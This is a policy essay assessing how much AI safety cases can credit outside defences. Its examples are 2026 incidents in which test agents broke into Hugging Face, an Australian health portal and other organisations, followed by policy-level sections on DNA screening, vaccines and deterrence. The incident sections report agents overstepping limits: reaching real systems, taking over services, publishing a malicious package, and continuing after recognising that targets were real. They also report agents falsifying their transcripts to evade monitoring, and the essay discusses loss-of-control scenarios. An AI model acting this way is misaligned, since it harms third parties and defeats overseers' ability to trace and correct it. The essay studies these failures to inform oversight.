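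OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June an alert led responders to the cybersecurity test that would later produce the attack, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July another alert led responders to an internal service that agents had taken over. They shut it down, and cybersecurity testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The 19 July alert concerned later activity on OpenAI's own machines, so there is no record of an OpenAI alert for the attack on Hugging Face itself.

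Hugging Face did better, but its detection was slow relative to the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises a longer report that Hugging Face released on 27 July. Several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody put them together in time. The agents took roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, 7,677 of them on Saturday 11 July. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

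The agents' last action came on 13 July, after the security team cut network access, but the attack was already slowing. The agents took 7,677 actions on 11 July and 3,892 on 12 July. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a Redwood Research colleague to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. If those runs simply finished, part of the drop in activity was due to luck.

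The damage was small. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents accessed five datasets containing solutions to cybersecurity tests, and found no changes to its public models or packages. But the limited damage is weak evidence of resilience, because METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had administrator-level access for more than a day, which another intruder could have used to delete data.

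### Medicare: 84 days to an email

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending obtained non-public files from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website about Australia's health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, adds that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

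One outside defence, the institute's, held that night, but the agent moved on to the next website, which was weaker. An attacker who will settle for any unpatched water utility would likewise move on from a well-defended one. A developer would therefore be wrong to record the institute's success as a stopped attack.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the first access to OpenAI's notification on 10 September. Nobody knew about the access for up to 55 of those days. OpenAI's security team documented the incident by 12 August at the latest, after a review that it said covered billions of agent runs. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days after that. It attributed this second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too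 long’*.

The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, which attracts hoaxes and which staff checked once a day. They opened it about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard nine days after the email. Services Australia could have shortened the delay after the email with a better mailbox, but it could have shortened the first 84 days only by detecting the intrusion itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why government systems had failed to detect it.

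For 29 days, OpenAI knew of a working way into a government server and the server's owner did not. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, later said that the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is even roughly right, 29 days was a long time to leave the server open to anyone else who found the same flaw. OpenAI puts incidents that affect third parties on what it calls a "Slow Track" for publication. It makes sense to delay publication while a flaw is open, but that is no reason to delay telling the owner privately.

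None of these accounts names anyone who stopped the agent. The harm stayed small because the portal held aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. With the same detection and delays, a break-in at a system full of medical files could have caused severe harm.

In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including mandatory reporting of AI-caused breaches within a fixed time, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The length of the reporting period was still unclear. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. Such a rule could shorten the 29 days between discovery and notice, but it would do little about the 55 days before discovery unless it also made developers look harder for breaches.

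### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own test runs two days later, on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. By 24 July, staff had found six in which a Claude model broke into one of three real organisations. They sent out notices on 27 July. The two organisations they had reached by 30 July had not detected anything.

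The earliest incidents dated from April, so at least 88 days passed between the first break-in and the notice, slightly more than in the Australian case. Unlike in that case, almost all of the delay came before discovery, because nobody had looked. Anthropic gave notice three days after it discovered the break-ins.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised each time that the system was real and carried on. The research model broke into a company's web application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three cases. Even if there were a trend, a developer could hardly list an agent's decision to stop as a downstream defence.

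Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour. No other outside defence in these cases worked so quickly without human intervention, but 15 systems had already run the package. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from that scanner, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. The scanner itself exposed the company to the attack, so counting it as an extra layer of protection would have been a mistake in this instance.

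PyPI's success also did not stop Anthropic's tests, so it would not count as a catch in the formula by Clymer and colleagues. Anthropic learned of the package only from its own review and then informed PyPI. When outside defenders catch an AI agent but don't know whose it is, they protect their own users, but the agent can still try elsewhere.

### How much credit the record supports

Of the four victims for which there is public information on detection, only Hugging Face had noticed the break-in before the developer told it. Hugging Face is an unusual victim because it is an AI company with its own security staff and enough computing power to run large models during an emergency. A hospital or a small software firm is probably more like the organisations that noticed nothing.

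The true share of victims that noticed may be lower than one in four, because the count leaves out break-ins that neither the victim nor the developer noticed. Suppose agents break into 100 organisations, 20 of the organisations notice and trace the attack to its source, and the developer's review finds half of the other 80 break-ins. The public then hears of only 60 of the 100 cases, and victims seem to have noticed a third of the break-ins when they noticed a fifth.

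Tracing a break-in to the agent's developer is also hard. Hugging Face investigated for days with good tools and still could not identify the developer until OpenAI called. A victim with fewer resources might well have recorded an ordinary hack and stopped investigating. Agents have also done more than the disclosed cases show. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour that METR had documented across the major AI companies.

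The dates should also be treated with some caution, because the only source for what OpenAI and Anthropic knew, and when, is the companies themselves. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, but their remit excluded the company's own investigation and its plans for fixing things. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it. Anthropic was still discussing an outside review with METR when it published. The Medicare case is better documented, at least from the moment the email arrived, because the government had to hand over its correspondence.

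Neither Hugging Face nor PyPI had agreed to serve as a safeguard for another company's tests, and Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock to clean up. If the AI developers had asked beforehand, Hugging Face could have requested a list of server addresses, a phone number and notice of when the tests would run. With those, it might have traced the attack on the first day.

It could also have asked for help with its investigation. When its responders fed the attackers' commands to commercial AI models for analysis, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, because they could not tell an investigator from an intruder. The responders had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model on their own machines, which let them do in hours what would usually have taken days. A developer's safeguards can therefore weaken the outside defence that its safety case relies on. (Hugging Face said this was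 not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a model of their own ready.)

These incidents support a fairly narrow resilience claim, that a well-staffed AI platform can notice and evict a large and noisy group of agents within a few days. A safety case could give this a little credit against harms that take weeks, such as the slow theft of a large archive, but none against harms that an agent can finish in an afternoon. OpenAI does not seem to be asking for more credit than this, since the plan in its technical report covers its own containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

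### Whether society could absorb a loss of control

In all these cases, the developer could still switch the agents off. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and had shut down the model family by 23 July, except for one leftover version that it found on 29 July. Researchers usually reserve "loss of control" for worse cases, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. A victim who traced an attack by such a system would have nobody to contact who could switch it off.

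One of Bernardi and colleagues' examples of what society might adapt to is a gradual loss of human control. Organisations hand over more and more important decisions to AI systems, each time for reasons that seem sensible, until people can no longer steer the result. The three forms of adaptation they describe apply fairly easily here. A law could reserve some decisions for people (avoidance). A company could require a second, human opinion before acting on the largest decisions (defence), and it could keep enough trained staff to take the work back (remedy). The remedy is the fragile one, because a company that has relied on AI for ten years may find that the people who knew how to do the job have retired.

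The obvious objection is that the harm from a full loss of control has no known upper bound. A backup generator helps a hospital because power cuts end. If AI systems that nobody can stop keep acquiring resources, the harm might not end, and there may be nobody left to repair it. If nobody can bound $D$, the damage term in the uplift formula, a defence that halves it doesn't show that the risk is below any threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction supports the same conclusion, since a full loss of control is the clearest example of a harm from which a society cannot recover.

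The best reply accepts this about the end state and looks at the road to it. An AI system would probably have to do a good many bounded things first, such as stealing credentials, renting computers and copying itself, and outsiders can notice those. Downstream defences would then lower the *probability* of an irrecoverable loss of control, even though they could not reduce its severity. Suppose that an agent has to get into ten organisations before nobody can shut it down, and that each notices one time in four, as in the small sample above. If the ten are independent, the chance that none of them notices is

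$$0.75^{10} \approx 0.056$$

or about 6%. That is a real reduction, and a developer could in principle claim it.

The 6% deserves little weight, though, because it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the organisations' failures are independent, and one skilled agent may get past every defence. If one agent in five can evade all ten organisations, the chance that all ten miss an agent is at least 20%, however well they detect the other four.

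Agents may also get better at hiding their actions. Developers, not victims, found four of the five break-ins in the table, and Anthropic did so by reading its models' transcripts. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence by a co-author of that investigation, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. A safety case that used the detection record of 2026 for a more capable model would assume that later agents will be as easy to detect as these were.

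Detection also has to lead to a shutdown. Hugging Face evicted the agents on 13 July, and OpenAI stopped the tests a week later. The delay did little harm because the agents had mostly finished. If agents were copying themselves to other networks, a week's delay could make them impossible to stop.

A developer might claim a small reduction in the probability of sudden loss of control if it had arranged beforehand who would call whom and how fast it would act, but it should claim no credit for society's ability to live with the result. Gradual loss of control gives outsiders more time but less to notice. A stolen credential is clearly a problem and sets off an alarm in a well-run company, but a board that lets an AI system set next year's budget has broken no rule, so no one has a reason to alert security.

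## Vaccines, surveillance and DNA synthesis screening against AI-assisted biological attacks

AISI's example safety case is about a novice who makes a pandemic pathogen, and it leaves society's defences out of scope. There are roughly four layers of defence against such an attack. Companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse dangerous orders, disease surveillance can find an outbreak early, respirators and cleaner indoor air can slow its spread, and vaccines and drugs can protect people from the disease. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of policy proposals published in June, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to invest in all four layers and warns that surveillance systems and stockpiles take years to build and "cannot be stood up in a crisis".

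Screening lowers an attacker's chance of success ($p$ in the uplift formula). The other layers lower the damage from a successful attack ($D$), and how much they lower it depends heavily on when they start to work.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies. To screen an order, a company compares it with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. If the company finds a problem, it can ask questions, refuse the order or tell the police. In IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio write that they compared more than 200 other points where defenders could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as screening.

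Estimates of how much of the industry screens depend on whether they count orders or companies. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites experts who think 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. IFP treats screening by more than 80% of companies as a goal for 2030. The two are compatible if the companies that screen take most of the orders. The share of companies matters more for a safety case, because an attacker can order from one that doesn't screen.

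The best public data on screening quality come from NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. Since August 2025, NIST has supplied a monthly test of 1,000 sequences, including 200 that a company should flag and 200 that it should not. NIST does not grade the rest. As of July 2026, the median company flagged 96.75% of the sequences it should have, missing six or seven of the 200. The pass mark is 95%. But companies run the test themselves, and one that does no screening has little reason to take part. The test also covers only the software, so a company could pass it and still ship a flagged order to the wrong customer.

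NIST has also tested the whole process on a small scale. It makes reference materials for disease tests, and in 2025 it began ordering DNA that contained fragments of the smallpox and mpox viruses. Of twelve orders, companies followed up on nine before supplying anything and filled three without asking. These results do not establish a failure rate of one in four, because a company may have recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. For the same reason, the nine follow-ups are weak evidence of how companies would treat a customer who lies.

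Screening has done worse in tests where the customer looked less trustworthy. Sentinel Bio's staff had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome sent to their shared office, and nobody asked them any questions. They have also worked on or reviewed three unpublished studies, and report that screening across the industry is inadequate to deter, stop or monitor a determined attacker.

They say those studies are kept private to avoid disclosing weaknesses and to leave attackers unsure which companies screen. Both are good reasons, but readers of a safety case should be able to check its evidence. A developer could cite the unpublished results to a government reviewer with the right clearance. In a public safety case, it could claim only that screening helps by an amount no published test has established.

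### Whether partial screening is worth anything

Gammack, who heads a DNA synthesis company, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that "one provider’s failure can undermine everyone else’s work". If so, a developer should claim almost no protection from screening until every company screens. IFP disagrees, arguing that an attacker who cannot tell which companies screen risks an investigation with every order. Its model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, follows an attacker who may give up, succeed, or be refused and try again. In the model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% barely helps, but screening becomes much more effective once coverage passes 50–60%.

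A simplified version shows where this pattern comes from. Let $c$ be the share of companies that screen, $e$ the chance that a screening company stops a dangerous order, and $q$ the chance that a stopped order ends the attacker's efforts, usually because the company reports it and the police act. If the attacker chooses companies at random and keeps trying, the chance of eventually getting the DNA is

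$$\frac{1 - ce}{(1 - ce) + q\,ce}$$

With $e$ at 90% and $q$ at 50% (both invented), the results are:

| Companies that screen | Attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 90% | 32% |

Raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% lowers the attacker's chance of success by 5 percentage points, while raising it from 80% to 90% lowers it by 12. Reporting matters as much as coverage. If a stopped order ends the attempt only one time in ten, the attacker's chance of success at 80% coverage rises from 44% to about 80%. If companies refuse orders but nobody follows up, a patient attacker always succeeds eventually. A developer that wants credit for screening therefore also needs evidence that the police follow up on stopped orders.

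IFP supports its argument by comparing DNA screening to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had LoJack, because thieves could not tell which cars had it. The comparison probably overstates how well DNA screening would work. Car thieves steal repeatedly, so even a small risk per theft adds up, whereas an attacker may need to place only a few orders. IFP also finds that patchy screening gives almost no protection, which is hard to reconcile with LoJack's success at such low coverage.

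Gammack's view is closer to the truth at today's level of coverage, and IFP's would be closer at the level it is aiming for.

### The American screening policy of November 2026

The United States is trying to move the industry from one state to the other. Its 2024 framework required people with federal research money to buy from companies that screen, but let companies vouch for themselves. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

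Under the new policy, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that NIST has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will send test orders to see whether suppliers comply, and a buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, which must block any job that verified software has not authorised.

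A safety case signed in late 2026 could cite these measures only as plans, since the policy does not take full effect until October 2027. The policy does not cover buyers without federal funding, a later administration can change it, and NIST's duties depend on the agency's budget. NIST is still developing a test set for sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, while the existing set uses sequences of 200.

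*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that the policy may also lead companies abroad, which it does not legally cover, to adopt screening to keep access to American customers. In at least one case, a German supplier bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA synthesis screening a legal requirement (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Their companies can therefore hardly claim in a safety case that mandatory screening is already in place.

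Screening may also get weaker as AI improves. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, because of advances in the previous six months, screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, and that the abilities of AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further fixes. They expect the fixes to work, but say screening could still become less robust than they had hoped, in which case Sentinel Bio would move its money elsewhere. A developer should take this warning from one of screening's main supporters seriously, especially if its new model is better at biology than those that existed when NIST ran its tests.

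For now, a prudent developer would calculate the risk as if DNA synthesis screening offered no protection, and check whether the release is still acceptable. If it is acceptable only when screening is counted, the developer is relying on a risk reduction that nobody has publicly measured.

### How early measures decide what a vaccine is worth

Once a contagious disease is spreading, the number of cases after $t$ days is roughly

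$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

where $N_0$ is the number of cases at the start and $T$ is the time cases take to double. Small changes in $T$ have enormous effects over 100 days:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 100 days | Growth in cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 20 | 1,048,576-fold |
| 10 days | 10 | 1,024-fold |
| 20 days | 5 | 32-fold |

Suppose a vaccine is ready 100 days after doctors notice an outbreak of 1,000 cases. If cases double every 20 days, there will be 32,000 by then, and nearly everyone can still benefit from the vaccine. If they double every 5 days, the same calculation gives about a billion. A real outbreak would slow before that, as fewer people were left to infect, but the vaccine would still arrive too late for a large share of the people it was meant to protect.

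If people pass the disease on about five days after catching it, preventing around 40% of transmission is enough to slow an outbreak from doubling every five days to doubling every 20. This reduces the number of people each case infects from two to about 1.2. If protective measures prevent half of transmission, the outbreak stops growing.

A developer therefore can't treat the layers as independent reductions in $D$. If masks fail, the vaccine comes too late and loses most of its benefit too, so a developer who estimates that masks halve deaths and vaccines halve them again can't assume that only a quarter will remain. The safety case should model the outbreak as a whole, with a date for each measure, and show what happens if the early ones fail.

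### Early detection

At the fast rate, cases double every five days, so the date of detection can matter as much as the speed of the vaccine. The delay before detection has varied widely in past outbreaks. The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in the first half of December 2019, and the World Health Organization learned of the cluster on 31 December. The West African Ebola epidemic probably began in December 2013, but laboratories did not identify the virus until March 2014. Ebola cases took weeks to double, which limited the epidemic's growth over those three months. At the fast rate, cases would have grown about 260,000-fold in 90 days.

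Wastewater testing can reveal an infection before doctors see a patient. In 2022, British health officials found poliovirus in London sewage samples taken between February and June. They offered vaccine boosters to the city's young children, although nobody had been paralysed. In New York, a man became paralysed that June. Tests on stored sewage later found the virus in a sample from April, which could have given about two months' warning if it had been tested for polio at the time.

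Laboratories in both places looked for a virus they already knew. Detecting a new or altered pathogen requires sequencing all the genetic material in a sample and searching for anything suspicious or growing fast. Anthropic recommends funding such "pathogen-agnostic" systems at local, national and international levels. They are harder to run because the pathogen makes up a tiny fraction of what is in the sewage.

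In a city of a million people, a surveillance system that raises an alarm once 1% of the population has been infected would do so at 10,000 infections. A system ten times as sensitive would raise it at 1,000, about 17 days sooner if cases double every five days. A laboratory that takes a week to process each sample would reduce that lead by 7 days, during which cases grow 2.6-fold.

A resilience claim about detection should therefore state which sites take samples, how often they do so, how long results take, and how many people would be infected before an alarm. The operator can test most of this by adding a harmless genetic marker to samples and timing the report. "The country has wastewater surveillance" is too weak a claim, since New York was already collecting the samples in 2022. Detection saves people only if someone acts on it, so a safety case should count it only together with the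 measures it triggers.

### Protective equipment and cleaner air

Respirators can be the first measure used, because they work against any airborne pathogen, even one that hasn't been identified. The material in an N95 respirator, the standard American type, must filter out at least 95% of test particles. The effect on an outbreak also depends on how many people own a respirator, whether it fits and how much they wear it.

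In March 2020, the US health department said the national stockpile held about 1% of the roughly 3.5 billion masks and respirators that health workers would need in a year-long pandemic. The stockpile had distributed tens of millions of respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. A safety case that accurately cited those respirators in 2008 could therefore have been out of date by 2010.

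Behaviour also limits the effect. In a randomised trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers handed out masks and encouraged people to wear them. Mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. These were cloth and surgical masks, so respirators would probably do better, and people might wear them more consistently against a deadlier disease. But 9% is well below the 40% needed to lengthen the doubling time from 5 days to 20.

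Anthropic proposes stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers rather than for everyone. If these workers account for a fifth of all transmission and respirators prevent 90% of that share, each case infects 1.64 people instead of 2, and the doubling time rises from 5 to 7 days. Over 100 days, that means about 50 times fewer cases. The larger benefit may be indirect, since the rest of the population can stay at home only if essential workers keep the power, water and food supply running.

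Better ventilation and filters clean indoor air, which protects people without relying on them to remember to wear protective equipment. But these systems have to be in place before an outbreak, and Anthropic suggests starting with buildings such as hospitals, schools and transit hubs.

Equipment is among the easier defences to audit. A reviewer can count respirators, check their expiry dates and ask who is responsible for handing them out. A developer could reasonably claim that hospitals in a named region would keep working during an outbreak if the stock exists and staff have practised with it. Claiming that respirators would slow the outbreak among the general public would require much better evidence than anyone has.

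### Vaccines and drugs

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December, far faster than any earlier vaccine against a new disease had been authorised. Designing the vaccine took little of that time. Moderna gave the first volunteer a dose of its own vaccine about nine weeks after the sequence was published, and trials and manufacturing took most of the remaining months.

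CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants to reduce the 326 days to 100. The G7 countries endorsed this "100 Days Mission" in 2021. The plan relies on doing most of the work in advance, by developing prototype vaccines for each virus family and agreeing on trial designs.

Two African outbreaks show what that preparation can achieve. Rwanda began giving people a trial vaccine against Marburg virus in October 2024, nine days after it declared an outbreak. Uganda started a trial of a vaccine against the Sudan species of Ebola in early 2025, four days after its declaration. Both vaccines already existed, and only the trials had to start. These were advances in readiness for known viruses, but they provide little evidence about how long it would take to make a vaccine for a pathogen that nobody had prepared for, and an attacker might choose or create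 such a pathogen.

The difference between 326 and 100 days is large even in a slow outbreak. If cases double every 20 days, 1,000 cases grow to 32,000 in 100 days and to about 80 million in 326.

Vaccines also have to reach people after they are authorised. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage during the COVID-19 rollout, although it was the fastest in history. A safety case that measures worldwide damage should therefore count the time until most people are immune. The 100 Days Mission does not promise to cut that time to 100 days. Drugs that work against many viruses could fill part of the gap, because governments can stockpile them before an outbreak. Anthropic lists them among its research priorities, which suggests that a developer should not yet count on them.

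### Agents that do not spread from person to person

Anthrax is different because it very rarely passes between people. An attack harms those it exposes, but the number of victims does not double every few days. Slowing transmission therefore does not help, and a new vaccine that takes 100 days arrives after the victims have recovered or died. The outcome depends on how fast doctors recognise the disease and whether the right treatment is already stored nearby.

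After someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians in 2001, 22 people fell ill and five died. Health officials advised about 10,000 others who might have been exposed to take antibiotics for 60 days, and none of them developed the disease. Many may not have inhaled enough spores to fall ill anyway, so the antibiotics can't be credited with protecting all of them. A safety case can still describe this kind of defence precisely, by specifying a drug known to work, the number of doses and the delivery time. American planners aim to get antibiotics to the whole population of a large city within 48 hours, and a city can test that in a drill.

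A developer might therefore earn more credit for medical countermeasures against non-contagious agents than against pandemic ones. $D$ is also limited in an attack with a non-contagious agent, because the attacker has to expose each victim directly. But the credit applies only to agents for which the stock was bought, since antibiotics, for example, don't work against viruses or most toxins.

### When vaccine capacity shrinks after the safety case is signed

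On 5 August 2025, the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million in total. Plans for a fast response rely heavily on mRNA vaccines because manufacturers can adapt them to a new virus by changing the genetic sequence they carry. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the vaccines did not protect effectively against infections of the upper airways such as COVID-19 and flu. Many vaccine scientists disputed this, citing the vaccines' strong record of preventing severe illness and death.

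The department allowed some late-stage contracts to finish, and companies kept their factories for existing mRNA vaccines. The country therefore still has the technology, but it lost vaccine candidates and trials that would have shortened the response to some future pathogens. Other funders have replaced a little of this. In May 2025, the department had already cancelled awards worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Moderna for pandemic flu vaccines. That December, CEPI agreed to pay up to $54.3 million towards a late-stage trial of Moderna's H5 bird flu vaccine.

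A developer might have signed a safety case in July 2025 that assumed a vaccine would be ready in 200 days. If the cancellations added 60 days (an invented figure), infections would grow another eightfold before the vaccine arrived, even with a doubling time of 20 days. The risk would have risen without any change to the model. The developer could have learned of the cancellations from the news, unlike the quiet expiry of a stockpile, but it could not have restarted the projects. Under the rule in AISI's example, it would have had a month to bring the risk back below the threshold, and the only means under its control would have been stronger safeguards or tighter access.

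A developer that wanted to count vaccines towards its safety case would need to name the vaccine programmes it relies on, have someone monitor their budgets, and decide in advance what it would do with its model if one of them closed. It should also check whether the safety case would hold without the largest programme. If it would not, a single government decision to close that programme can make the release unacceptable after millions of people have begun using the model.

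### What developers' biological risk judgements rely on

Anthropic has published the most detailed judgements, which separate help with known chemical and biological weapons ("CB-1") from help with new ones ("CB-2"). When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger protections as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give such help to people with a basic scientific education.

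In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". The mitigations in its summary for known weapons are all measures that Anthropic runs:

- classifiers that block dangerous answers in real time
- bug bounties and other red-teaming, with fixes for the jailbreaks they find
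- searches for jailbreaks that are widely available
- manual checks on users who are exempt from the classifiers
- security against theft of the model's weights

For new weapons, the February summary lists only continued monitoring of what the models can do. It does not credit DNA screening, surveillance or vaccines with reducing risk in either category, so its list would not change if a government closed a vaccine programme.

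The ratings may still depend on outside defences, since "very low" describes the risk of harm in the real world. As with OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" standard, readers can't tell how much of the judgement rests on assumptions about those defences, because Anthropic gives no figure for the real-world risk.

The judgements in later system cards are mostly about capability, which makes them closer to inability arguments. In the *Claude Fable 5* system card, from June 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it does not cross the CB-2 threshold, which it calls "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It placed the later Claude Opus 5 above the CB-1 threshold and below the CB-2 threshold.

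Laboratory evidence partly supports the more reassuring judgements, at least for older models. IFP describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with access to language models from mid-2025. The models gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but participants who had them did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. Sentinel Bio, which helped fund the trial, expects later trials with better models will probably find an effect.

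The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, for eleven months, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic searched the conversations, found no clearly concerning misuse, and thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk. In August 2026, it nevertheless raised its February risk rating from very low to low, partly because the discovery made other unknown gaps seem more likely.

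Anthropic made that correction for a safeguard, but it is also a good model for how to treat outside defences. The company found that a layer had been missing, reconsidered the period when it had relied on that layer, and published a worse rating. It could do this because the safeguard was on its list. If the risk report omits an outside defence, that defence can fail without prompting a similar review.

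The same August report changed the CB-2 threshold. It used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said its models might provide significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The change is partly justified, because "significantly help" is vague and could describe a good textbook. But the new wording allows models to give more help before stronger protections become mandatory, so safety depends more on other defences that could stop a capable attacker from causing an epidemic.

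Outside reviewers could ask how much a risk rating depends on those defences. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* encourages Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments. An assessor who could see the reasoning behind a "low" rating could ask Anthropic what vaccine timeline and level of DNA screening it had assumed, then recalculate the risk without those assumptions.

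## Legal deterrence of people who misuse AI

The law may deter some people from attempting an attack, which would reduce the number of attempts in the uplift formula, whereas vaccines and DNA screening matter only after somebody has decided to attack. But an estimate of attempts based on past attacks already includes the effect of existing laws, so a developer who lowers the estimate to account for that deterrence counts it twice.

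A DNA company that refuses a suspicious order practises deterrence by denial. If it also reports the customer to the police, it adds deterrence by punishment.

Denial is easier to put in a safety case than punishment. A reviewer can test whether the company refuses the order, and a refusal stops that order even if the customer isn't discouraged at all. Punishment deters people only if they expect it. Bernardi and colleagues note that although courts impose penalties after the harm, the disincentive acts before anyone uses the AI system harmfully. Jailing someone who has released a virus doesn't help the people already infected. It reduces risk only if it prevents that person's next attack or deters others.

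### What a punishment claim needs

A developer who relies on fear of punishment is assuming that five things will happen:

1. Someone notices the misuse.
2. Investigators trace it to a particular person.
3. That person is somewhere the police can make an arrest.
4. Prosecutors bring a case and win it.
5. People who are considering the same crime expect all of this to happen to them.

The chance of punishment is the product of the first four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

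$$P(\text{punished}) = P(\text{noticed}) \cdot P(\text{traced}) \cdot P(\text{within reach}) \cdot P(\text{convicted})$$

Multiplying invented values of 50%, 40%, 50% and 80% gives 8%. Doubling the prison sentence doesn't change this result. If a foreign government shelters the attacker, the chance of an arrest is zero, so the product is also zero no matter how good the detective work is.

Deterrence depends on people's own estimate of this number, which may be far from the true value. Someone who wrongly believes that AI companies report every suspicious chat to the police might give up at once, while someone who has never heard of a company reporting anyone may ignore a monitoring system that works well.

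### The evidence from ordinary crime

*Deterrence*, a review of decades of research by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the penalty. The sentencing studies he finds most convincing gave mixed results. In California, people who faced a very long sentence for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than a similar group who did not. But longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and young people in Florida did not measurably reduce their offending at 18, when they became liable to adult penalties. Citing a new law with a twenty-year sentence for AI-assisted attacks therefore adds very little to a developer's safety case.

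The evidence that policing deters crime is stronger. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force, and robberies rose sharply. In a randomised experiment, roughly doubling police patrols at high-crime spots reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as sentinels, whose visible presence makes a crime look too risky to attempt. He doubts that better investigation after a crime does much to raise the chance of an arrest.

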